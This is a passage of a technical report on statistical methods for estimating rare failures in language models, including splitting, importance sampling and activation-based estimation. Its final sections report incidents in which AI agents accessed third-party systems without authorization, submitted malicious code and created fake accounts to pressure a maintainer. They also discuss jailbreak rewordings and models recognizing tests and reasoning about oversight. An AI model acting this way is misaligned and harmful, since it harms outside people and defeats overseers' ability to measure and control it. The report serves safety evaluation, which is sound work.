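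A proposal model can also become unsuitable if the developer changes the definition of failure after building it. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no proposal model. It samples only from the tested model and devotes more of the samples to partial answers that seem likely to end in failure.

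## Reaching rare failures in stages

Testers can also reach rare failures with *multilevel splitting*, which needs no proposal model or reweighting. They collect runs that come somewhat close to failing and use them to find runs that come closer. This requires a score that rises as a run approaches failure.

### How splitting works

Suppose every run gets a score, and a run fails if its score reaches some limit. The tester sets several levels below that limit. A failing run has to pass all of them, so the failure probability is a product:

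P(failure) = P(passes level 1) × P(passes level 2, given level 1) × … × P(fails, given the last level)

Each factor can be large enough to measure with a modest number of runs. The tester usually sets each level after seeing the scores, so that the top tenth of runs pass.

For example, a tester makes 1,000 ordinary runs, keeps the 100 with the highest scores, which define the first level, and uses them to make 900 new runs that also pass that level. The top 100 of the combined 1,000 runs define the second level, and so on. If 100 of the 1,000 runs in the sixth group are failures, the estimate is 0.1^6, or one in a million. This takes 5,500 runs in total. If the runs within each group were independent, the standard error would be about 23% of the estimate, and plain sampling would need about 18.5 million runs to match that precision.

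To make a new run, the tester changes a surviving run slightly at random. If the changed run falls below the current level, the tester rejects it and counts the old one again. Otherwise, the tester accepts it with a probability that depends on how likely it is, compared with the old run, under the original distribution. This rule, called Metropolis-Hastings, keeps the surviving runs in their original proportions. The runs form a *Markov chain*, a sequence in which each run depends only on the one before.

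Runs that share an ancestor are similar, so the true error is larger than 23%. Making many changes to each copy makes the runs less similar, but every change requires another run.

### What the score has to do

The score has to distinguish between harmless runs. If it is 1 for a failure and 0 for everything else, all harmless runs tie and there is no top tenth to keep, so the tester has to return to plain sampling. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent whose tool calls together delete important data. A tester can clearly tell whether this has happened, but has no natural measure of how close a harmless run came to it.

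The ideal score for an unfinished answer is the probability that it ends in failure. Before the first token, this is the overall failure probability, which the tester is trying to estimate. Computing the score exactly means adding up the probabilities of all continuations that end in failure, and there are too many possible continuations to check, since GPT-2 can write about 10^47 different texts of ten tokens. Training a model to predict the score is also hard, because a failure that occurs once in a million runs provides only about one positive example per million runs.

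A score can also lead samples towards one kind of failure and make them miss another. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, give the example of a system with two random inputs, each drawn from a standard bell curve. The system fails if the first input exceeds 4 or the second exceeds 5. The first kind of failure is about 110 times more common, but near typical values the score improves faster towards the second. In a typical test, all the samples had moved towards the rarer kind by the second level, and the estimated failure probability was far too low.

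With 500 samples per level, the typical error was a factor of about 80. The average over 10,000 repetitions was nearly right because a few large overestimates offset many underestimates. A tester who runs the method once would probably get an underestimate.

To remedy this, Kanjilal and Bect divide the possible inputs into regions and keep some samples in each. When the dividing line separated the two kinds of failure, the typical error fell to a factor of about three. When one region contained all the common failures and half of the rarer ones, the error hardly changed. The remedy therefore works best if the tester already has some idea where the failures are.

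### From engineering to neural networks

Splitting goes back to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris on particle transmission. In 2001, Au and Beck introduced *subset simulation*, a version of splitting that engineers use to estimate how often structures fail.

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) applied splitting to neural networks. One test covered 500 safety properties of a network that predicted whether two cars would collide. Formal proofs had already shown that 172 of these properties could be violated and 328 could not. Splitting found violations of all 172, while plain sampling missed eight, even with ten billion samples per property. Both methods correctly estimated a zero probability of violation for the other 328. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling.

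They also estimated how often small random changes to an image make a classifier mislabel it. A good score is readily available here, namely the network's score for the highest-scoring wrong label minus its score for the right one. Their estimates agreed with those from plain sampling wherever that was feasible, including for a network with about two million parameters.

These networks take little compute to run. At each level of the collision test, Webb and colleagues made 1,000 changes to each of 10,000 inputs, which required ten million network evaluations. That would take a very large amount of compute if each evaluation were a long answer from a large language model. Webb and colleagues warn that the method may not suit cases with a capable attacker, who can search for a failure that random changes would almost never produce.

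### Rewriting stories in small steps

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) adapted transition path sampling, a method from statistical physics. They asked how often a model with eight million parameters that writes simple children's stories produces text that is very hard to read. They measured difficulty with a standard readability index based on word and sentence length, in which a score of 14 corresponds to university level. They also studied texts to which the model assigns unusually high or low probability.

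All the texts were 100-token continuations of one prompt about a rhinoceros. At each step, the method cuts a text at a random point and has the model rewrite the rest. If the new text is harder to read, it replaces the old one. If it is easier, it replaces the old one with probability

e^(−b × drop in score)

The bias b determines how strongly the method favors hard texts. Dorman and colleagues raised it in ten steps, which replace the levels used in splitting. They then combined the texts from all the steps and corrected for the known biases. The correction requires only the scores, not the model's token probabilities, so outsiders could use the method on a commercial model that lets them supply the beginning of an answer.

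The new method and plain sampling each used about 400 million tokens per score, which gave plain sampling 4.2 million samples. Plain sampling found few or no texts with extreme scores. The new method could estimate frequencies orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling could, with much narrower error bars relative to the estimates.

Dorman and colleagues had no independent reference for these extreme scores, so they checked whether the estimates were stable. Doubling the number of steps changed some estimates by nearly their full value, and they consider these likely to be right only to within an order of magnitude. High scores also did not reliably indicate advanced prose, since many of the texts rated hardest to read were strings of repeated syllables such as "rururu".

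### A test on events with known probabilities

Yang and colleagues tested the same rewriting method on GPT-2 Small, using their events with known probabilities. In each event, a chosen token appears somewhere in a ten-token text. The score was the average log-probability of that token. The method used 128,000 texts per event and an estimated 1.38 times as much compute as Yang and colleagues' own method, including training.

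| Token | Reference probability | Rewriting guided by the score | Yang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| mere | 6.2 × 10^-4 | 6.0 × 10^-4 | 6.2 × 10^-4 |
| atten | 1.1 × 10^-5 | 7.4 × 10^-6 | 7.5 × 10^-6 |
| iminary | 1.8 × 10^-6 | 0 | 2.4 × 10^-6 |
| sembly | 1.2 × 10^-7 | 0 | 9.4 × 10^-8 |
| soDeliveryDate | 1.4 × 10^-8 | 0 | 1.3 × 10^-8 |

The rewriting method worked for the two most common events but never produced the other three, all rarer than one in 100,000. A standard check compares several chains with each other, but it may not reveal this problem, because the chains can agree even when they all miss the failure.

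This is a good reason not to rely on one untuned search, but it is weaker evidence against the method in general. Yang and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, and they used the same weak biases for every event. These raised the share of texts containing "mere" only from 0.06% to 0.10%, whereas the trained proposal model produced the word in 62% of texts. Stronger biases might have produced the rarer tokens.

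### Learning the score from examples

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, replace the handmade score with one learned from data. A neural network turns each input or answer into a list of numbers, and the score measures how close that list is to those of known failures. Subset simulation then sets the levels as usual. (A different approach, in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applies splitting directly to a language model's internal activations.)

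Wang and colleagues first tested SCARCE on a classifier of handwritten digits, estimating how often random changes to an image cause an error. A million random changes to each of 100 images gave an average error rate of 0.403%. The five learned scores gave averages between 0.402% and 0.403%, while subset simulation with a handmade score gave 0.96%. The researchers report that the learned scores had 400 to 500 times less error, but they attribute the handmade score's poor result to badly set thresholds. An event with a probability of 0.4% is also common enough to estimate by plain sampling.

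The second test concerned jailbreaks. One model repeatedly reworded harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a third model, Llama Guard, judged the answers. SCARCE computed its score from Llama Guard's internal state. The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, depending on the turn. To make a successful attack a rare event, Wang and colleagues assumed that only a small fraction of users, such as one in 1,000, are attackers, and multiplied the success rate by that fraction. The event is rare because of this assumption, so the test provides little evidence about whether the method can find failures that are rare in the model itself.

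The learned score does not separate jailbreaks from other answers perfectly, so SCARCE estimates how often answers exceed a cutoff and then applies a correction:

P(jailbreak) = P(score above cutoff) × precision / recall

Precision is the share of answers above the cutoff that are jailbreaks, and recall is the share of jailbreaks that are above the cutoff. The estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average, but the reference rates themselves were uncertain by about 28% in either direction. Measuring precision and recall also requires labeled answers to the same kind of attack, which already show roughly how often the attack succeeds. When Wang and colleagues reused the correction for another kind of attack, the error was about 42%, and a new correction reduced it to 2.9%.

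SCARCE's guarantee limits how far its final estimate can be too high, but not how far it can be too low. If no level's estimate is too high on average, there is at least a 95% chance that the final estimate is less than 20 times the true value.

### Answers that run on and on

Some failures have a natural score, such as the length of an answer. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduces RareTrap, which uses length to estimate how often a model wastes computing power by writing 20,000 tokens or more. A second test uses a measure of repetition as the score.

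Splitting requires small random changes to prompts, but what counts as a small change to a text is not obvious. RareTrap draws 200 random numbers and uses a fixed formula to turn them into a prompt of 40 tokens. The formula relies on how a chosen language model, the surrogate, represents tokens as numbers. Changing the 200 numbers slightly gives a new prompt that is often similar to the old one. The prompts are strings of tokens rather than ordinary requests. The method needs only the tested model's answers, so it also works on commercial models.

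For Qwen3-14B, the longest tenth of the first 1,000 answers had at least 440 tokens. In the next group of 1,000, the longest tenth had at least 645. In the third group, 33.1% reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated chance of an answer that long was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.331, or 0.33%. The estimate took 2,800 answers.

Eshra and colleagues tested ten open-weight models, eight of them with two sets of prompts, one based on the tested model's own tokens and one based on those of the small model Qwen3-0.6B. For five of these eight, the table shows the estimated share of prompts that led to at least 20,000 tokens.

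| Tested model | Prompts based on its own tokens | Prompts based on Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

Using different prompts changed Nemotron's estimated failure rate by a factor of 59 and reversed its ranking against Mistral. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the estimates as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as forecasts of how often the failure occurs in use.

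They also tested two commercial models on the Qwen3-0.6B prompts. GPT-5.4, at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, reached 20,000 tokens on an estimated 1.3% of prompts. In nearly all of these cases, its hidden reasoning used up the token limit, so the user would have received no answer. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the estimate was 0.034%, based on 3,700 answers. The same number of plain samples would contain about one such case on average. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the original prompts for Sonnet, so this rate partly reflects the filter.

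Eshra and colleagues tested the method by running it five times in each of four settings. In every setting, the average estimate fell within the 95% interval from plain sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these tests covered. They also warn that ties can bias the estimates, for example when many answers have the same length.

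## Estimating rare failures from a model's internals

Splitting and importance sampling both need to find actual failures, and they give an estimate of zero if they find none. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a US nonprofit, want to estimate the probability of a failure without finding any input that causes it. They hope to calculate it from the model's weights and its *activations*, the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

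The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes an imaginary engineering assistant that must never propose anything catastrophic. A second program, the catastrophe detector, checks each proposal. Suppose the detector raises an alarm only if a proposal is extreme in 20 ways at once, and each occurs on one input in 100. If they are independent, the probability of an alarm is (1/100)^20, or 10^-40. No practical amount of sampling would find such an input, but a few thousand samples are enough to estimate each of the 20 probabilities.

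The result depends heavily on whether the 20 extremes occur independently. If one unusual kind of request causes all of them together, the probability could be as high as one in 100.

### The hash example

SHA-256 is a hash function, a fixed procedure that turns any text into a string of 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find a text that produces a chosen string. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. If one particular string counts as a failure, importance sampling would estimate the probability of failure as zero because it would not find a failing input. But the probability is easy to estimate if we treat the hash as random, with all 2^256 strings equally likely. The probability of failure is then 2^-256, or about 10^-77.

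This works because the designers of SHA-256 tried to remove every usable pattern. Training creates patterns in a language model, and a harmful behavior may be one of them. So although the example shows that estimating an event's probability can be far easier than finding a case where the event occurs, it doesn't show that assumptions of randomness hold inside a trained model.

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives an example closer to AI safety: a model that behaves well until it concludes from the documents it reads that the year is 2032. Testers may be unable to write a convincing newspaper from 2032, but they can randomize details such as the president's name, so that a few of the many combinations might lead the model to that conclusion. Suppose three neurons each detect one detail, and the model misbehaves when all three are active. A method that found this structure could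 estimate the probability of misbehavior even if no tested newspaper activated all three.

### A test with known answers

Wu and Hilton compared several methods on events whose probabilities they could measure. They used transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with one, two and four layers. The prompts were strings of 21 to 34 tokens, with most tokens drawn independently at random. The eight prompt distributions included English words, Spanish text, hexadecimal characters and pieces of Python code that ended in a colon.

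The model always chose its most likely next token, so all the randomness came from the prompts. A "failure" meant the model chose one particular target token. Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts from each distribution, then picked up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each method had a budget of about 65,000 forward passes (runs of the model on one prompt), so plain sampling would rarely produce a target token even once.

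Two of the methods use importance sampling on the prompts. Both rely on gradients, which show how a small change in the input would affect the target token's score. The simpler method treats each position separately and makes tokens that raise the score more common there. The other takes a random walk through whole prompts, replacing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that raise the score only in combination.

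### Quadratic Logit Decomposition

The alternative is *activation extrapolation*. It fits a distribution to the activations from ordinary prompts and calculates how much of that distribution lies where the failure would occur. Wu and Hilton's best version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), uses the model's last layer, where 512 numbers determine the scores of all 48,262 tokens in the vocabulary. It has five steps:

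1. Run the model on n random prompts and record the 512 numbers for each.
2. Shift and rescale the numbers so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally.
3. Find the point nearest the average at which the target token would get the highest score. The direction from the average to this point is the one that matters most for the target.
4. Split each prompt's numbers into a part along that direction, a, and a remainder, b.
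5. Combine every a with every b, including those from different prompts. The estimate is the share of combinations in which the target token wins.

With 65,536 prompts, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations. The software avoids checking each one by sorting the values of a. For any given b, the target token scores highest only when a lies within a single range, so the software can look up how many of the sorted values fall within that range.

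QLD helps most when a and b contribute equally to the failure. Suppose both follow bell curves and the failure occurs once in 100 million runs on average. Plain sampling needs about 100 million runs to see it. QLD needs about 10,000 runs by Wu and Hilton's formula if a and b matter equally, and about 28,000 if b matters twice as much. If only a matters, recombining the parts does not help.

QLD also assumes that a and b are independent, but the second step only makes them uncorrelated. For example, if a follows a standard bell curve and b always equals a² − 1, the two are uncorrelated even though a determines b. QLD would then pair values of a and b that no prompt can produce together, and running more prompts would not correct the error.

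### Why the losing method still attracts interest

Importance sampling gave the best estimates. The table gives errors as factors, converted from Wu and Hilton's average squared errors on a logarithmic scale. A factor of 5 means an estimate was typically five times too high or too low.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
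| Bell curve fitted to the target's score margin | 11.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

The random walk did best on the largest model, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. Many of the raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A tester would not know those probabilities, so the errors in practice would be larger than these.

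QLD improved with many more samples, but its error leveled off above that of importance sampling. Wu and Hilton conclude that QLD's independence assumption is the main problem.

Wu and Hilton still prefer activation extrapolation as a research direction, partly because of cases like the hash and partly because developers could train a model to lower its estimated failure probability. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding inputs that cause failures and training on them, which developers already do in adversarial training. An estimate based on activations needs no such inputs, so it might help remove failures that nobody has found. Wu and Hilton did not test this kind of training.

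The Alignment Research Center reports in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* that it did not try more advanced sampling methods because it was more interested in activation extrapolation, so the true gap between the two approaches may be larger. However, QLD ignores everything before the last layer, and Hilton hopes for methods that also use the intermediate layers.

### Splitting applied to activations

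*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026) fits the last layer's activations with a distribution that has heavier tails than a bell curve, then applies splitting to the activations. The splitting score is the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token. The random changes at each level favor typical values. Small changes are easier to define for activations, which are lists of numbers, than for text.

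On Wu and Hilton's test, the new method's estimates were centered closer to the true probabilities than QLD's, which were generally too high, especially for the rarest tokens. One likely reason is that QLD can pair an extreme *a* from one prompt with an extreme *b* from another, even if no prompt produces both. Importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens.

The new method's errors varied more from token to token than QLD's, and it takes more computation. Its fitted distribution still treats the rescaled activations as independent, and a poor fit in the tails led to some severe underestimates, mainly for hexadecimal prompts. The method can also reach activations that no real prompt would produce. Its developers present the results as diagnostic evidence, not as a safety certificate.

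### How to score estimates of rare events

The ranking of methods depends partly on how researchers score errors. Squared error works badly for tiny probabilities. If the true probability is 10^-9, an estimate of 10^-6 is a thousand times too high, but its squared error is only about 10^-12.

Wu and Hilton mainly used the Itakura–Saito loss, where p is the true probability and q the estimate:

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

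The loss depends only on the ratio of the two numbers. It is also a *proper scoring rule*, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. But it is infinite for an estimate of zero, which is why Wu and Hilton needed their adjustment. It also penalizes underestimates much more than overestimates.

The July 2026 work replaces it with the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, which adds up the following quantity over all values t between p and q, then multiplies the total by p^(α − 2):

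|t − p| / (t + ε)^α

The small number ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The setting α controls how much more the loss penalizes underestimates than overestimates. With α = 2 and ε = 0, this is the Itakura–Saito loss, while α = 1.5 penalizes both errors equally. The table shows the loss when ε is negligible.

| Estimate | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
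| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 100 times too high | 16.2 | 3.6 |
| 100 times too low | 16.2 | 94.4 |

With α = 1.5, the new method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With α = 2, QLD did better than the new method, because its errors were mostly overestimates. That setting penalizes an estimate 100,000 times too high only about as much as one 14 times too low. A developer deciding whether to release a model may want such caution, but it leads to more false alarms.

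The true probabilities are also uncertain. A token with a probability of 10^-9 appears only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts, so its measured probability has a standard error of about 48%. The new method's advantage is mostly among rare tokens, where this uncertainty is largest.

### Trying to match sampling without samples

Since 2025, the Alignment Research Center has worked on the more basic question of whether analyzing a network can always be at least as accurate as sampling it with the same amount of computation. *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes that it can and calls this the *matching sampling principle*. Under this principle, every network should have an explanation of its structure, no longer than roughly the network itself, that an algorithm can use to reach this accuracy. People may find the explanation as incomprehensible as the network.

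The principle is a conjecture about "mechanistic" methods, a term that has no formal definition yet. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives an informal rule that a mechanistic method never assumes unseen behavior resembles observed behavior. Suppose a rough analysis puts a network's average output at 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 random inputs. A sampling method would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic method would count those 100 outputs but keep its estimate of 0 for all other inputs until the network's structure gave a reason to change it. This seemingly rigid rule guards against a model that behaves well only when tested.

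The main result so far concerns untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons with random weights and inputs drawn from a bell curve. (This Wu is not the Wu of Wu and Hilton.) A multilayer perceptron is a simple network in which each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and then typically replaces negative results with zero.

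Their method, *cumulant propagation*, calculates a statistical summary of each layer's activations from the previous layer's summary until it reaches the output, without running the network on any input. Each summary consists of averages, variances, correlations and higher-order terms that measure departures from a bell curve. In a wide random network, activations stay close to a bell curve, so a few terms describe them well.

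For networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions of the method had about a thousandth of the squared error of sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, the advantage was 10 to 100 times. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues also proved that, for a fixed depth and a small enough error, the method's speed advantage grows in proportion to the width. The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions, while the main experiments used functions that replace negative values with zero.

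The advantage was larger for rare events. One test estimated how often a value in the network's last hidden layer exceeded 3, with a computing budget equivalent to 5,695 samples. The typical error was below 30% for events with a probability of about one in 570,000, which have only a 1% chance of appearing in that many samples. The method was more accurate than all the alternatives down to probabilities of roughly one in 50 million. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the current software often takes longer to run than sampling, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*.

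### Trained networks

Training can make a few specific higher-order terms important, and a method that keeps only lower-order terms would miss them. The Center therefore wants to monitor a network throughout training and record new structure as it appears.

There is also a theoretical reason to watch training rather than analyze only the finished network. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. If someone could scramble a model's weights in the same way, no practical analysis of those weights would find a hidden failure, but a record of how the network's structure arose during training might reveal it.

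The Center's researchers have not yet fully solved any nontrivial problem of identifying such structure. In 2025 they reported substantial progress on networks with two layers of weights in which only the second layer is trained. *A Mike's-Eye View* calls continued failure on simple examples a potential "huge red flag".

Estimation remains difficult for deep networks, even random ones. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invites outsiders to improve the methods, with at least $100,000 in prizes. Contestants may use sampling, although the Center expects the best solutions to avoid it. The final round, described in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, used random networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep. It closed to submissions on October 17, 2026.

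### From one token to an agent

All these tests were much simpler than the situations that deployed agents face. The transformers had at most four layers and produced a single token in response to nearly random text. A developer worried about a particular token could block it. An agent reads long, meaningful instructions, writes thousands of tokens and uses tools whose results depend on the outside world. A serious failure may take many steps that are each harmless alone.

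For more realistic failures, such as faulty code, Wu and Hilton suggest using a second model's judgment to define what counts as a failure. An estimation method would then have to analyze both models and all the text that passes between them.

Real prompts also follow no known formula, unlike the inputs in the experiments with random networks, which followed a bell curve. The Center's researchers accept that they must use samples to learn what people ask, such as how often they want help with homework. They consider this safer than judging the model by samples of its behavior, because training may have shaped the model to look good to its testers, while nothing has shaped people's questions for that purpose.

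## Why measured rates can fail in use

A failure rate describes a model under particular conditions: certain prompts, certain tools, certain users and a certain number of copies running at once. A test can measure the rate correctly and still mislead if those conditions change. When only the mix of prompts changes, the error has a simple limit. Let δ be the share of prompts that someone would have to replace to turn the test mix into the mix in use. A per-prompt failure probability lies between 0 and 1, so

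|failure rate in use − failure rate in the test| ≤ δ

A small change in traffic has little effect on the rate of a common failure but can greatly increase the rate of a rare one. If 0.1% of the traffic is new, a measured rate of 5% is still between 4.9% and 5.1%, but a measured rate of one in a million could have risen to one in a thousand.

### Kinds of prompt that the test missed

Suppose a model fails half the time on a certain kind of prompt, and one prompt in ten million is of that kind. A test of a million random prompts has a 90% chance of including none of them. Ten billion uses would include about 1,000 of them, and the model would fail on about 500.

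If a model passes a test of a million prompts without a failure, the rule of three excludes only failure rates above three in a million. That still allows up to 30,000 failures in ten billion uses, so the 500 failures are well within the bound. The bound can fail if the rare kind of prompt becomes much more common. If a new product raises its share to one in 10,000 prompts, the same model causes 500,000 failures. Williams and colleagues list new applications, world events, third-party tools and seasonal habits among the things that can change ChatGPT's traffic in this way.

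Testers can at least estimate how much of the traffic will be unfamiliar. If they sort a million prompts into kinds, the share of future prompts that belong to an unseen kind is roughly the number of kinds that appeared exactly once, divided by a million. The statistician I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953 and credited Alan Turing with the idea. If 2,000 kinds appeared once, about 0.2% of future prompts will be of a new kind, or 20 million in ten billion uses. The estimate depends on how finely the testers sort the prompts, and it doesn't measure how often the model fails on the new kinds.

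In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents, spanning seven runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real third-party systems during cybersecurity tests. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own tests and training, and found no other case as severe, which gives a rate of about one in 69 million. But when Anthropic simulated an exercise of this type that could not be solved within the permitted systems, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time.

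The figure of one in 69 million shows how much a large collection of transcripts can dilute a situation in which a model usually fails. It is not a failure rate in use, because those transcripts are not a sample of what users do. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misbehavior this severe, and none had included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope.

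Testers can use a wider test distribution that gives worrying kinds of prompt far more weight than they have in use. If 1% of a million test prompts belong to the rare kind above, which fails 50% of the time, the tester sees about 5,000 failures. Multiplying that failure rate by the kind's true share of prompts gives its contribution to the overall rate, five in 100 million. But this works only for kinds of prompt that someone has thought to include. Anthropic added a misconfigured exercise to its tests only after the incidents, and expects other gaps to remain.

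### Low rates that come from a lack of opportunity

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also widened its tests after an incident in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge with several models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. Nine of these were among Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs, and one was among the other models' 79 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

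*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) then measured how often models do this in 100 simulated scenarios, each of which starts with a summary of earlier failed attempts at a challenge. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave in its written reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
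|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Mythos 5's 60% rate in the simulation is almost three times its rate in the original runs, even though the simulation counts only the final step of an attack. This may be because every simulated scenario begins with the model already stuck, while in the original runs it could first make progress legitimately.

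GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but possibly for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would not work. A failure requires both willingness and opportunity, so GPT-5.5's rate could rise if someone gave it better tools. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why attack rates rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, and from GPT-5.5 to the later OpenAI models. They treat the stated reasons as only indicative, because many transcripts contained several.

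The two rates of zero are also less precise than they look. Mythos 5.1's rate of 0.3% suggests that each model had about 300 runs. With zero failures in 300 independent runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1%, but it rises to 3% if runs of the same scenario always end the same way.

### Attackers who choose the worst prompt

A failure rate is an average over prompts that people mostly send for ordinary reasons. Someone who wants a harmful answer looks for the prompt most likely to produce one and sends it repeatedly. Their chance of getting a harmful answer depends on that prompt's failure probability and the number of tries, not on the average.

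In tests by Angell and colleagues, rewording a request greatly changed the chance of a harmful answer. Over ten tries, Llama-3.1-8B has about a one in 770,000 chance of giving a harmful answer to the original request about spreading xenophobia, but a 96% chance with the riskiest rewording.

A low average failure rate protects against attackers who search at random. If the rate is one in a million, an attacker who draws prompts at random from the usual mix and tries each once needs a million tries on average. But attackers can also use near-failures to guide their search, much as multilevel splitting does, and they can share what they find. Suppose a model fails 100 times in a billion ordinary uses. One user then finds a prompt that causes a failure half the time, and 10,000 others each try it once. Those tries make up only about one use in 100,000, but they add 5,000 failures and raise the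 failure rate about fiftyfold.

Jones and colleagues forecast worst-query risk, which is the risk from the worst of n prompts drawn at random from a distribution. This is closer to the risk from an attacker, but a skilled attacker may write prompts unlike any in that distribution.

Developers hire people to attack their models and record how many attempts or hours a success takes. They can also limit retries. If the best known prompt works 1% of the time, an attacker who loses the account after five attempts has a 4.9% chance of success, compared with 95% for someone who can make 300 attempts. An attacker with 60 accounts can also make 300 attempts, so the chance of success is again 95%.

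Even without a hostile user, a long task can give an agent many chances to misbehave, much as an attacker's repeated attempts would. The seven runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work on a task. If each of 1,000 steps carries an independent 0.1% chance of breaking the rules, the chance of at least one violation during the run is 63%. Testers can predict little about such runs from a rate measured on single answers or short tasks unless they also know how the risk builds up from step to step.

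### Models that recognize tests

A mix of test prompts can match real use in topic and difficulty and still differ in one respect that matters, namely that the model can tell it is a test. Suppose a model suspects a test in a share a of the test runs and a share b of real uses. It fails with probability g when it suspects a test and h when it does not. Then

measured rate = a × g + (1 − a) × h

rate in use = b × g + (1 − b) × h

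If a is 90%, b is 5%, g is zero and h is 1%, the measured rate is 0.1% and the rate in use is 0.95%. More test runs would give a more precise estimate of the 0.1% rate, but would not bring it closer to the rate in use.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Across random pairs of one test item and one real-use item, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test item as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with a human baseline of 92%.

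By 2026, GPT-5.2 could identify nearly all of OpenAI's standard tests. Williams and colleagues also measured what they call metagaming, in which a model considers in its written reasoning how its work is overseen. Metagaming occurred in 0.12% of GPT-5.2's real conversations and in 62% to 76% of its runs in two groups of alignment tests. A monitor judged that such reasoning affected the model's decisions more often in those tests than in replayed conversations.

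The AISI results are hard to interpret because models may recognize that they are being tested. Mythos 5, which attacked most often, raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs. Newer Claude models raised it much more often and attacked in at most 1% of runs. They may attack less because they have better values, because they are better at noticing such tests, or both. Järviniemi and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

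Recognizing a test can also raise a measured rate. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning correctly included a statement that the results of its commands were fabricated. A model that attacks an imaginary target might leave a real one alone, so GPT-6 Astra's 32% rate may overstate the danger. Anthropic had a similar problem when it tested Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in a simulation of its own incident. Both models took severely harmful actions roughly 30% of the time, but in every case only after stating that the environment was simulated.

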